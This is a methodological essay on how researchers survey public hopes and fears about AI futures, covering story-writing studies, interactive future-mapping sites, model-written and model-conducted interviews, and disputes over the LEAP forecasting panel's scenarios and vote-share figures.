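The chatbot briefing probably encouraged stories about individuals, because it described "personal chatbots" that schedule appointments and summarise texts, and it required a plot with characters. The briefing less obviously explains why harms to society were five times as common as benefits to society, so that contrast is better evidence of what the writers thought.

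The news briefing listed three weaknesses of generative AI: inaccuracy, missing attribution and bias. All three appeared in the stories, and inaccuracy was among the most frequent concerns. None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harm, which experts often raise. Kieslich and colleagues attribute this partly to low public awareness and partly to their own instructions, which directed attention to the media.

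Responses to the two descriptions in *Particip-AI* show a similar pattern. The description of Tech-X mentioned stories, illustrations and paintings, and 13.4% of the tasks people listed for it involved artistic expression. The description of Tech-X 10 left these out and mentioned processing huge amounts of data. Artistic tasks fell to 3.4%, while data analysis rose from 8.9% to 17.4%. Tasks that address society's problems also rose, from 0.3% to 8.7%, which Mun and colleagues take as a sign of public interest in such uses. That may be right, but everyone answered about Tech-X first and may not have wanted to repeat themselves. A split-ballot experiment with different descriptions of the same technology would show how much the examples affect the answers.

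Instructions can also create differences between groups. In the news study, consumers wrote more about well-being and content creators more about the quality of journalism. The researchers see this as the benefit of including people with different experience. However, they had also told each group to make the main character a member of that group, so consumers wrote about consumers. If they had assigned the characters at random, they could have separated the effect of the writer's experience from that of the character's role.

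The bonus adds a bias towards drama. A future in which chatbots change very little may be the most plausible, but it makes a dull story and hardly meets the definition of a scenario. Neither study compared stories written with and without a bonus, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Ranking other people's fears

The platform behind *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* combines free writing with a vote. Its 330 US participants matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They first rated their fear and hope about AI from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. They then browsed a gallery of 100 prominent people in AI whom *Time* magazine chose in 2023. The gallery included views that the researchers had extracted from the magazine's interviews. Each participant then saw ten random pairs of statements, imagined looking back from ten years in the future, and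 chose the statement in each pair that they wished "we spent the money on". At the end, the site showed participants their own portrait next to the influencers they most resembled.

When participants wrote in their own words, the most common theme was job loss, with 144 mentions, followed by better social services, especially medicine, with 74. In the vote, however, "Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights" came first, scientific breakthroughs came second, and none of the top ten statements was about job loss.

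All 40 statements in the vote came from the influencers, and participants had to read the views of at least five influencers for their answers to count. The result is therefore the public's ranking of the influencers' concerns. The ranking also depends on the question being about money. Avoiding the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th out of 40, which may mean that people saw it as a poor use of funds rather than a small danger. Small differences in rank mean little because each statement appeared in at most about 165 comparisons, so its share of wins has a margin of error of around eight percentage points.

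The researchers then calculated how far each group of influencers was from the public:

misalignment = Σ mᵢrᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of times the group mentioned statement i, and rᵢ is the statement's place in the public's ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. Suppose a group mentions one statement three times and another once, and the public places them at 0.1 and 0.9. The group's score is (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. Random mentions would give 0.5. Influencers under 38 were closest to the public, and older ones were furthest away. But the score misses any public fear that no influencer mentioned, which would be the most serious kind of misalignment.

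The comparison of men's and women's fear and hope ratings is unusable as published, because men are less hopeful than women in the results section but more hopeful in the discussion.

### Turning texts into themes

Researchers cannot average stories, so they code them by giving each relevant passage a label, such as "job loss", and grouping the labels into themes. For the news study, two researchers each read the same 30 stories and agreed on a set of labels. One of them then coded the rest and added labels as needed. The final scheme had ten themes and 50 specific impacts. It counted job loss and unemployment as separate impacts, though another team might well have combined them.

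Mun and colleagues coded about a quarter of their answers by hand and had the language model GPT-4 code the rest. They compared its labels with their own on 78 hand-coded questionnaires, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The values were 0.77 or higher for the groups that participants named, but only 0.51 for the benefits of developing a use. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 75%. The 52.5% who mentioned freeing up time and effort could therefore have been a noticeably different figure with another coder.

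For the *Hall*, software grouped sentences with similar meanings, and the researchers corrected the groups and kept one sentence from each. This left 86 distinct fears and 75 hopes. The totals depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as one. For example, the researchers merged a fear of losing "your own thinking and creativity" with a fear of losing writing skills, though some readers would keep the two apart.

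### Why a common theme is not a common opinion

If 30% of stories mention job losses, the other 70% of writers may be just as worried about them but have chosen another plot. How often a harm appears also does not measure how severe people think it is. In *Particip-AI*, a third of participants described economic harm from misuse and gave it an average rating of 5.4. Only about six people described misuse that would hold back progress, but they rated it 7.5.

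The absence of a theme is also hard to interpret. If the news writers had been a random sample, finding no mention of environmental costs in their 119 stories would suggest that fewer than about 2.5% of people would write about these costs when given this task, but far more might call them serious if asked.

Small samples also make it hard to compare groups. In the chatbot study, White participants were more likely than others to describe undesirable effects (59% against 44%). This was the only significant association of the 18 the researchers tested, and chance alone would produce about one. They treat the result as exploratory. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) collected stories about AI in legal disputes from citizens and legal professionals in the EU and the US, with 25 people in each of the four groups. If a theme appeared in ten stories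 from one group and six from another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Respondents' stories are more useful for finding scenarios than for measuring how common opinions are. The campaign group with the 2040 website could ask its visitors to write about the future, pick out the ideas its staff hadn't thought of, and then have a probability sample rate those ideas. Kieslich and colleagues suggest a similar second step for the news stories, in which other people judge how plausible, severe and likely the impacts they describe are.

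They also asked the news writers whether a law requiring labels on AI-generated content would change their stories, and 43 thought it would be highly effective. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) gives this kind of task to a language model, which rewrites a 300-word story as if new legislation were in force. A model can produce many more versions than volunteers can, but its versions are not the public's own accounts of the future.

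## Interactive sites and text written by language models

Interactive sites assemble a future from a visitor's answers instead of asking the visitor to write a story or pick one from a list. Most are meant to help visitors reflect and don't publish aggregate results, though they look like surveys, with sliders or multiple-choice questions and a result at the end. Their designs matter to pollsters because storing the answers would turn any of these sites into a poll. Language models can go further by writing a different text for each visitor or holding a different conversation with each.

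### Three sites that build a future

The *Map of AI Futures* is an interactive flowchart that one person built as a private project. Its nodes include questions about how AI develops, and its paths end in good, ambiguous or bad outcomes. For each question, the visitor uses a slider to set a conditional probability, which is the chance of an answer assuming that events have already reached that question. The software multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that lead to the same outcome:

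P(outcome) = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ), summed over all paths to that outcome.

The maker planned to let visitors submit their estimates to a combined forecast but lacked the time and energy to build this, so there are no pooled results. Visitors can share a personal link that contains their estimates.

The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, from 2026, uses a branching questionnaire instead of probabilities. Visitors answer about 20 of its roughly 50 questions, on subjects such as whether people can control AI and what governments do, and arrive at one of 28 endings, grouped into 13 families that include "The Plateau", "The Flourishing" and "The Ruin". The site also generates vignettes describing how each world event would affect the visitor, given their profession. Its maker, evanevan, calls it "a tool for thinking" in *A choose-your-own-adventure through 28 possible AI futures*. Visitors can copy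 a link to their result, but evanevan does not mention collecting or publishing answers.

The maker of the Technology Future Index wanted to counter pessimistic stories such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid AI progress can end in human extinction. Visitors start from one of four futures, called Walled Gardens, Open Frontiers, State Machine and Wild West. They then move sliders to express their views on technological change and regulation, and the dashboard updates its projected measures and a written summary. This maker doesn't describe collecting visitors' answers either. The projections come from the maker's formulas, so if a visitor speeds up technology and the economy grows, that growth is a result of how the software was written.

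Some similar projects do collect answers. For *AI Alternative Futures*, a graduate student asked readers of an online forum to rank characteristics that could influence AI progress. The Future of Life Institute has also surveyed volunteers on its website.

### What a flowchart does to the numbers

Suppose a good future needs three things to go right, and a visitor gives each a 70% chance. The good future then has a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. If the designer divides the same story into five steps and the visitor again sets every slider to 70%, the probability falls to 0.7⁵, or 17%, even though the visitor seems equally optimistic.

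The multiplication is correct, but visitors may not allow for the fact that each step should be more likely when a scenario is divided into more steps. To get 34% from five steps, they would have to set each slider to about 81%. The *Map of AI Futures* updates its totals as the sliders move, so a careful visitor can notice a surprising result and reconsider their settings. But someone who adjusts the sliders until the total looks right is only reporting the opinion they already had.

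Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps lowers the total most for the outcome that requires the most steps. If catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 70% probability, it gets 17% and all other outcomes together get 83%. If a good future is the outcome that requires five such steps, it gets the 17% instead.

Visitors also have to remember that the probabilities are conditional. Someone might think that strict regulation and safe AI each have a 50% chance, and that they will almost certainly occur together or not at all. The chance of both is then nearly 50%, but leaving both sliders at 50% gives 25%.

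One commenter on the *Map of AI Futures* got 8.9% for extinction and 1.1% for a good outcome, with the rest ambiguous. The commenter's own estimates were about 10% for extinction and 88% for utopia. The extinction figures nearly agree, but a poll that recorded the map's output would have counted an optimist as someone who sees almost no chance of a good future. The commenter suspected that the map lacked a few key paths.

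Another visitor wanted an extra branch because they thought a workable way to align AI with human aims was much more likely to be found after a pause in development than without one. Suppose this visitor puts the chance of alignment at 60% after a pause and 20% without one, and the chance of a pause at 30%. A single slider for alignment should then be set to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. If the visitor later raises the chance of a pause to 60%, the correct figure becomes 44%, but the slider stays at 32% unless the visitor recalculates it by hand.

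A branching questionnaire hides uncertainty, because someone who is 51% sure of an answer follows the same branch as someone who is 99% sure. If a visitor to the *Singularity Possibilities Map* is 70% sure of each of 20 answers, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Several paths can lead to the same ending, so the ending is more probable than that, but the visitor may still consider it unlikely.

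### Why naming more cases can raise a total

Dividing a chain into more steps tends to lower the probability at its end, whereas dividing an outcome into named cases tends to raise its total. Psychologists call this division unpacking. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge a possibility by weighing the evidence that comes to mind for it against the evidence for the alternative:

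P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the strength of that evidence, or "support". The phrase "AI causes a catastrophe" may bring only one or two examples to mind. A list that names an engineered pandemic, a war between automated armies, a loss of human control and "any other catastrophe" reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes each easier to picture. The support for the listed cases therefore often adds up to more than the support for the general phrase, even though both cover the same events.

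Suppose a respondent's support is 20 for catastrophe and 80 for no catastrophe, which gives catastrophe a probability of 20%. If the four listed cases have supports of 12, 10, 12 and 6, which total 40, the probability rises to 40/120, or 33%. Unpacking the good futures instead would make catastrophe seem less likely. The effect can also reverse when the named cases are far-fetched, because they draw attention away from more plausible ones.

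People also tend to start by dividing probability evenly among the options they see, and then adjust too little. Four of the 28 endings in the *Singularity Possibilities Map* are plateaus, in which AI progress levels off. If a pollster listed all 28 endings and respondents divided their probability evenly, plateaus would get 14%. They would get 8% if the pollster listed only the 13 families of endings. A split-ballot experiment in which half the respondents see the families and half see the endings would measure how much the choice of list affects the answers.

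### Comparing model-written and human-written text

*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, describes how experimenters can use these models to replace fixed texts with personalised and interactive ones. Several studies have compared such texts with ones written by people.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), 39 people, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated original vignettes about moral violations and new ones written by a GPT-5 model. The originals averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference within the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. The similar averages are reassuring, but they do not show that the two texts in any given pair are interchangeable, or that the general public would rate them as these participants did.

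An overall average can also hide a difference on one topic. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted fake news articles about climate, gender and vaccines. They trusted AI-written and human-written articles about equally, except that they trusted the AI-written anti-vaccine articles more than the human-written ones. A researcher who compared a model's anti-vaccine article with a person's pro-vaccine article could not tell whether a difference in trust came from the argument or the writer.

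Models also leave subjects out. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 write stories about the harms of generative AI. When they asked only for harms to well-being, 90% of the stories discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm. They then named a specific harm in each prompt, using the 50 impacts that Kieslich and colleagues had found in stories by human volunteers. Researchers can therefore have a model write their scenarios, but if they also let it choose the subjects, they may get many versions of the same few ideas.

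### Futures fitted to the reader

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories that people write with a model about their own lives. Participants filled in a form about their circumstances. The model then wrote an opening, predicted how the event would affect that person and combined the two into a plot. Participants continued the story for six or seven minutes, and the model suggested a short continuation when they paused. They accepted about 17% of these suggestions.

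One experiment, about cuts to science funding, involved 1,007 Americans. Another, about a cyberattack on satellites, involved 894 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write a personalised story, read an expert's vignette on the same issue, or use the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects of the personalised story in standard deviations.

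| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against the vignette | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, against the vignette | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a satellite story supported the policies more strongly than about 71% of those who read the vignette. Such an effect is useful to campaigners but a problem for pollsters, because a site that writes visitors a story about their own future and then asks what governments should do may be measuring opinions that the story has just created.

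The effect on policy support was also larger among people who knew little about science funding, and close to zero among those who knew more. Few people have thought much about particular AI futures, so a personalised AI scenario could well have a strong effect.

The experiments do not show that personalisation caused the difference. The personalised story about science funding described a 14-month wait for a specialist, while the vignette described a girl whose cancer a new therapy had cured. The two differed in mood and subject, and only one required any writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues say they tested the system as a whole and did not isolate its parts.

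Participants' complaints also show how personalised text can go wrong. Some found the 14-month wait absurd because the health problem in their own story was minor. Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite study, accounting for 37% of substantive complaints. The model also invented personal details, such as a call to an aunt who had died. Some participants became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy they were supposed to judge.

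*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects on policy views. US parents read either a factual climate report or a letter written by GPT-4 as if from the year 2050, by either a stranger or their own child. Parents supplied their child's name, age, gender and location to personalise the child's letter. Every version described one future with strong climate policy and one without. The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

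The letters did seem to make readers think the good future was less likely. On a seven-point scale, readers of the stranger's letter rated its likelihood 0.42 points lower than readers of the report, and readers of the child's letter rated it 0.30 points lower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it replicates, then changing a scenario from a report to a story can lower ratings on one survey question without affecting answers to another.

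One weakness of the comparison is that it includes only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Of these, 659 had read the report, 515 the stranger's letter and 480 the child's letter. If the groups were about equal in size before the exclusion, roughly 82% of the report group opened both futures, compared with 64% of the stranger's letter group and 59% of the child's letter group. Random assignment had made the original groups alike, but the parents who remained in each may have differed in patience or interest.

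The two studies' findings are compatible. Writing about one's own life is more demanding than reading a letter, and many Americans already have firm opinions on climate policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that firm opinions also explain why their science-funding story changed policy support so little.

### Interviews conducted by a model

Researchers can also use a language model to conduct interviews. The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which the company used its own model, Claude. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with accounts on its Claude website to an interview, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages. Each interview combined a set list of questions with follow-ups that Claude adapted to the person's answers. Anthropic then used Claude to classify the transcripts, recording one main hope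 for each person but every concern they had raised.

| Selected hopes | Share | Selected concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Transforming society | 9.4% | Existential risk | 6.7% |

The results describe Claude users who chose to be interviewed about AI by an AI. Anthropic acknowledges that active users have already found the technology valuable, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have made the answers more positive. The question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The words "for you" encourage personal answers, so the 9.4% share who hoped to transform society may understate how many people care about that.

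The model's follow-up questions also changed the results. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned family or free time only after a question about what productivity would make possible. Two people with the same hopes could end up in different categories if one received more probing questions than the other.

The classification adds further uncertainty. Unreliability was a concern for 27% of people in one analysis and 37% in another, which counted substantial mentions anywhere in the interview. Anthropic also rated each transcript's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more, which it counted as positive. One of its charts labels the remaining 33% "negative", but that group must include everyone with a neutral score of 4.

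In an earlier test, Anthropic (2025) used the tool to interview 1,250 professionals, of whom 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher out of 7. These ratings leave out people who did not finish, and the German experiment in *AI Conversational Interviewing* suggests there may be many of them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak to a model about migration, type to it or choose between the two, but could analyse only 571. They had to exclude about a quarter of the original group because the software could not match their interviews to their questionnaires, a fault that is easy to fix. Many others did not finish the interview, especially among those who had to speak. People who used voice produced about twice as many words as those who typed (an average of 609 against 300), but most people given a choice preferred to type.

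A fixed interview guide can also limit what people talk about, even when a chatbot lets them answer in their own words. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,058 chatbot interviews with US adults about AI's economic effects. They compared the themes with 22 they had taken from reports by organisations such as Gallup and Pew Research Center. Sixteen of the 22 came up in the interviews. The missing themes included mental health at work and the fairness of AI hiring tools, which the guide did not cover. Reddit posts also covered 16, as well as policy ideas that the reports lacked, such as a universal basic income.

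In Social Science Space (2026), a group of qualitative researchers raise a more basic objection. They question whether a model with no lived experience can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds. This matters most for studies of what an experience means to someone, and less for a pollster who wants to know which consequences of automation people mention.

### When everyone reads a different text

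Suppose the campaign group from the first section uses a model to rewrite its scenario for 2040 to fit each visitor's job. Teachers read about supervising silent classrooms, while nurses read about having more time for patients. If nurses rate the future 15 points higher than teachers do, the group can't tell whether nurses are more optimistic or just read a nicer story. To find out, it could show some teachers the nurses' text and some nurses the teachers' text, although those texts would no longer fit their readers' jobs.

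A fixed template reduces the problem because the software chooses the features of the future, such as the level of automation and who receives the profits, and the model only turns them into prose. *From Prompts to Preferences* recommends this division of labour, on the grounds that choosing the features is a theoretical decision that researchers should not hand to a model. A fixed detail can still mean different things in different stories, as the 14-month wait did.

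Researchers can catch many faults by testing the texts before the survey. *Simulating Policy Impacts* checked 150 pairs of scenarios by hand and removed 33. Powdthavee and colleagues recommend checking whether readers find a text artificial, exaggerated or implausible. Certainty also needs checking, because changing "AI may replace clerks" to "AI will replace clerks" changes the scenario. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared human-written scientific findings with model-written versions and said which sounded more confident, without knowing which ones a model had written. Pollsters could test draft scenarios the same way.

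Even a tested text has quirks, such as a vivid sentence or an unlikely name, so researchers should use several texts for each version of a scenario. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) used ChatGPT to produce two versions of each of six news articles, one with low AI involvement and one with high involvement. Comparing the two versions of each article removes much of the effect of its subject.

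The benefit of using several texts can be calculated. Suppose a researcher compares two versions of a scenario, with n people and k different texts for each version. The standard error of the difference between the average ratings is

√( 2 × ( t²/k + r²/n ) ),

where t is the standard deviation of the texts' effects and r is the standard deviation of ratings among people who read the same text. The table assumes 1,000 people per version, t = 5 points and r = 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

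| Texts per version | Readers per text | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.2 points |
| 25 | 40 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

With one text per version, the usual calculation leaves out t and gives a standard error of 1.1 points. A difference of ten points then looks conclusive, although it could easily come from quirks of the two texts. Recruiting more people would not reduce the error from the texts.

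Giving each person a different text produces the most precise average in the table, provided that the texts don't depend on who reads them. But the researcher then can't separate the effect of a text from the opinion of its only reader. With about 40 readers per text, the researcher can estimate both, though this gets harder with fewer readers. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, only six or seven people rated each of 234 scenarios, and the ratings varied so much that the researchers collected more for 18 scenarios.

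A multilevel model separates the effect of the version from the effect of the individual text. It represents each rating as the sum of an overall average, these two effects and the remaining variation among respondents. It also treats the texts as a sample from all those that the same procedure could have produced, so the conclusion applies to the scenario and not just to the particular wordings. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued for treating words and sentences as samples in this way.

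These methods work only if researchers store every text exactly as each respondent saw it, along with the prompt, settings and model version, because the same prompt may not produce the same text again. Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately varied the randomness and length of their software's suggestions. Changing the model can matter even more. When the German team tried GPT-5 shortly before their study, the interviews lost focus and included too many follow-up questions, so the team went back to GPT-4o, for which they had written their instructions.

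## Assigning probabilities to alternative futures

Respondents can also read several complete futures and say how likely each one is, instead of building a future step by step. The best-documented example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel consists mainly of experts, but members of the public answer the same questions. One of those questions led to a dispute over whether its scenarios influenced the answers and whether the results were probabilities.

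### Three versions of 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of a panel that began in June 2025 and answers new questions about once a month. The panel included 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research; 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments; and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the researchers weighted the group's answers to match the population.

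The first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an expert eight hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Reviews literature well, but rarely solves hard problems | Helps make rapid but incremental advances | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
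| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Cars | Cannot drive themselves everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Are also far safer, and drive off-road |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

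The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional in 2025 and costs no more. Since AI might advance quickly in software and slowly in robotics, respondents had to consider which scenario would match best overall. They predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute plans to hold that vote in December 2030 and score the predictions against it.

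On average, experts predicted that 28% of panelists would choose slow progress and 23% rapid progress, leaving about half for moderate. Superforecasters predicted 14% for rapid progress and the public 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts. The public usually expected slower progress. For example, the median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, while the median expert expected 18%.

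The public's higher figure for rapid progress may partly reflect uncertainty. Someone with no idea how the panel will vote might give each of the three scenarios a one-third chance, which is more than any group gave rapid progress. Members of the public also had to predict experts' opinions, so someone who expected rapid progress but thought experts would be slow to admit it could have given a low number.

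### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios assumed a great deal of progress. None described AI stalling at its 2025 level. Bouchard worried that respondents might anchor on the three scenarios, taking them as the range of reasonable opinion and settling near the middle. In a comment on a later post by titotal on the same online forum, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. The main evidence was the median forecast for a reliable general household robot on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was mid-2032.

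A LEAP report author replied on the forum that "best match" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, so anyone who expected AI to stall could choose the slow scenario. More scenarios would mean more reading, which could make the answers worse. The author added that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Another commenter found that last view hard to believe and suggested asking separately what AI can do now, so that disagreement about the present doesn't get mixed up with disagreement about the future.

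The reply explains that a vote for the slow scenario means "this slow or slower". But as Bouchard pointed out, respondents can follow that instruction perfectly and still be influenced by the range of scenarios they are shown.

To test whether the list of scenarios influences answers, a split-ballot experiment could give half the respondents a fourth scenario in which AI stalls. If the list has no influence, the new scenario should take votes only from the slow one, since people who expect AI to stall would otherwise have chosen that. If the predicted vote for rapid progress also falls, for example from 23% to 15%, the original list was probably pushing answers toward faster progress.

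Bouchard said LEAP was already testing the effects of framing and would share the results. The institute does not appear to have published any by December 2026. Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the institute in which asking for odds instead of percentages changed the answers enormously, but considered that a separate problem with measuring very small probabilities.

### The slow scenario in late 2026

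AI has already reached part of the slow scenario. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. By December, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This roughly meets the scenario's standard of handling half of all eight-hour freelance jobs.

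Driverless cars still fit the slow scenario, since services such as Waymo operate only in limited areas. Household robots are harder to judge because the survey's standards conflict. Its general rule requires a capability to be about as reliable as a human professional, but the slow scenario describes robots that need a predictable home and occasional human help.

Bouchard's estimate of less than 1 in 1,000 now looks far too low for the part about software, though the doubts about robots may prove justified. AI's progress does not settle the objection about anchoring, because a list of scenarios can push people towards a prediction that later turns out to be right.

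The larger problem is that the slow scenario is out of date. In June 2025 it described a future with noticeably better AI, but by December 2026 the part about software already describes the present. Choosing the scenario now means expecting AI to make little further progress in software in four years. If fewer people choose it than before, they may have become more optimistic about AI's abilities, or they may have noticed that the text is old.

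The campaign group from the first section would face the same problem if it kept using its 2040 scenario for several years. It could ask respondents which of the described changes have already happened, and define its slowest scenario as no further progress after the survey date. When it replaces an old scenario, it could run both versions in a split-ballot experiment to estimate how much of any change in responses came from the new text.

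Forecasts can become outdated even while a survey is running. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published the Mythos result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so anyone who answered after that could have known the result, unlike those who answered in April.

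### Measuring AI against past inventions

A scale based on past inventions goes out of date more slowly. In LEAP, respondents give the probability that AI will have reached each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 5 is a successful product such as a leading brand of windshield wipers, level 6 is the VCR, level 7 is credit cards or social media, and level 8 is electricity or the car. Level 9 includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is an event like the rise of humans.

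The panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025 and answered it again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. It uses each person's expected level, which is

expected level = Σ (level × probability of that level).

Someone who gives levels 7 and 9 a 50% chance each has the same expected level as someone who is certain of level 8.

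| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most individual answers changed little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. But the share of experts who gave their highest probability to level 8 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026.

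When the same people are surveyed twice, a change in the results can't come from a different mix of respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Repetition can cancel some framing effects too. If the wording raises every answer by 0.4 levels in both years, the measured change between years is still correct. This doesn't work if the wording's effect changes between surveys, as it may with the slow scenario. Answering questions about AI every month could also change the public group's views, making them less typical of other Americans.

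On average, the public expected AI to matter less than experts did. These averages treat every step on the scale as equal, though Silver designed it to be roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger effect than the one before. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether people would like it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about that separately in 2026 and found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

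### A share of the vote is not a probability

The second dispute about LEAP was over what its numbers meant. The original report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario. Bouchard questioned whether this was a probability, and titotal explained the problem in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The post distinguishes three quantities:

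- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that more panelists will choose "rapid" than any other option
- the percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid"

The survey asked for the third, a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the result as the first.

The probability that progress is rapid can differ from the probability that the panel chooses "rapid", because the panel might be wrong. In titotal's example, a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

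The second and third differ even if the panel never makes a mistake. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that the 2030 votes for slow, moderate and rapid progress will split 10/80/10, and a 10% chance that they will split 0/20/80.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the vote | 9% | 74% | 17% |
| Chance of getting the most votes | 0% | 90% | 10% |

If rapid progress has a 90% chance of getting a 10% share and a 10% chance of getting an 80% share, its expected share is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. It wins only in the second case, so its chance of winning is 10%. Reporting the expected share as the chance of winning would overstate that chance by seven percentage points.

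An option's expected vote share does not determine its probability of winning. Someone who is certain that the votes will split 9/74/17, with 17% for rapid progress, gives rapid progress no chance of winning. Someone who sees a 50% chance that it narrowly wins with 34% of the vote and a 50% chance that nobody votes for it also expects a 17% share. With three options, the winner needs more than a third of the vote, so the chance of winning must be less than three times the expected share. The experts' average forecast of 23% could therefore go with an average chance of winning anywhere from zero to almost 70%.

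Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to either 0% or 100%, because an eruption is hard to dispute. The expected share therefore equals the probability of an eruption, so someone who sees a 51% chance of one should expect an average share of 51%. But experts may well disagree about which scenario best matches AI in 2030, in which case the expected share and the probability differ.

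People may also have misunderstood which question they were answering. The full question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end that it asked about votes. According to titotal, one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The public group probably found it at least as confusing, and correcting the report cannot fix answers from people who misunderstood the question.

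The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict votes on the grounds that it may be impossible to say objectively in 2030 which scenario came true, but the institute can count the votes and check who predicted them best. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the method helps with stubborn respondents, because someone who would call any future "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what other experts will say. He did not think the error had a large effect on the report's findings.

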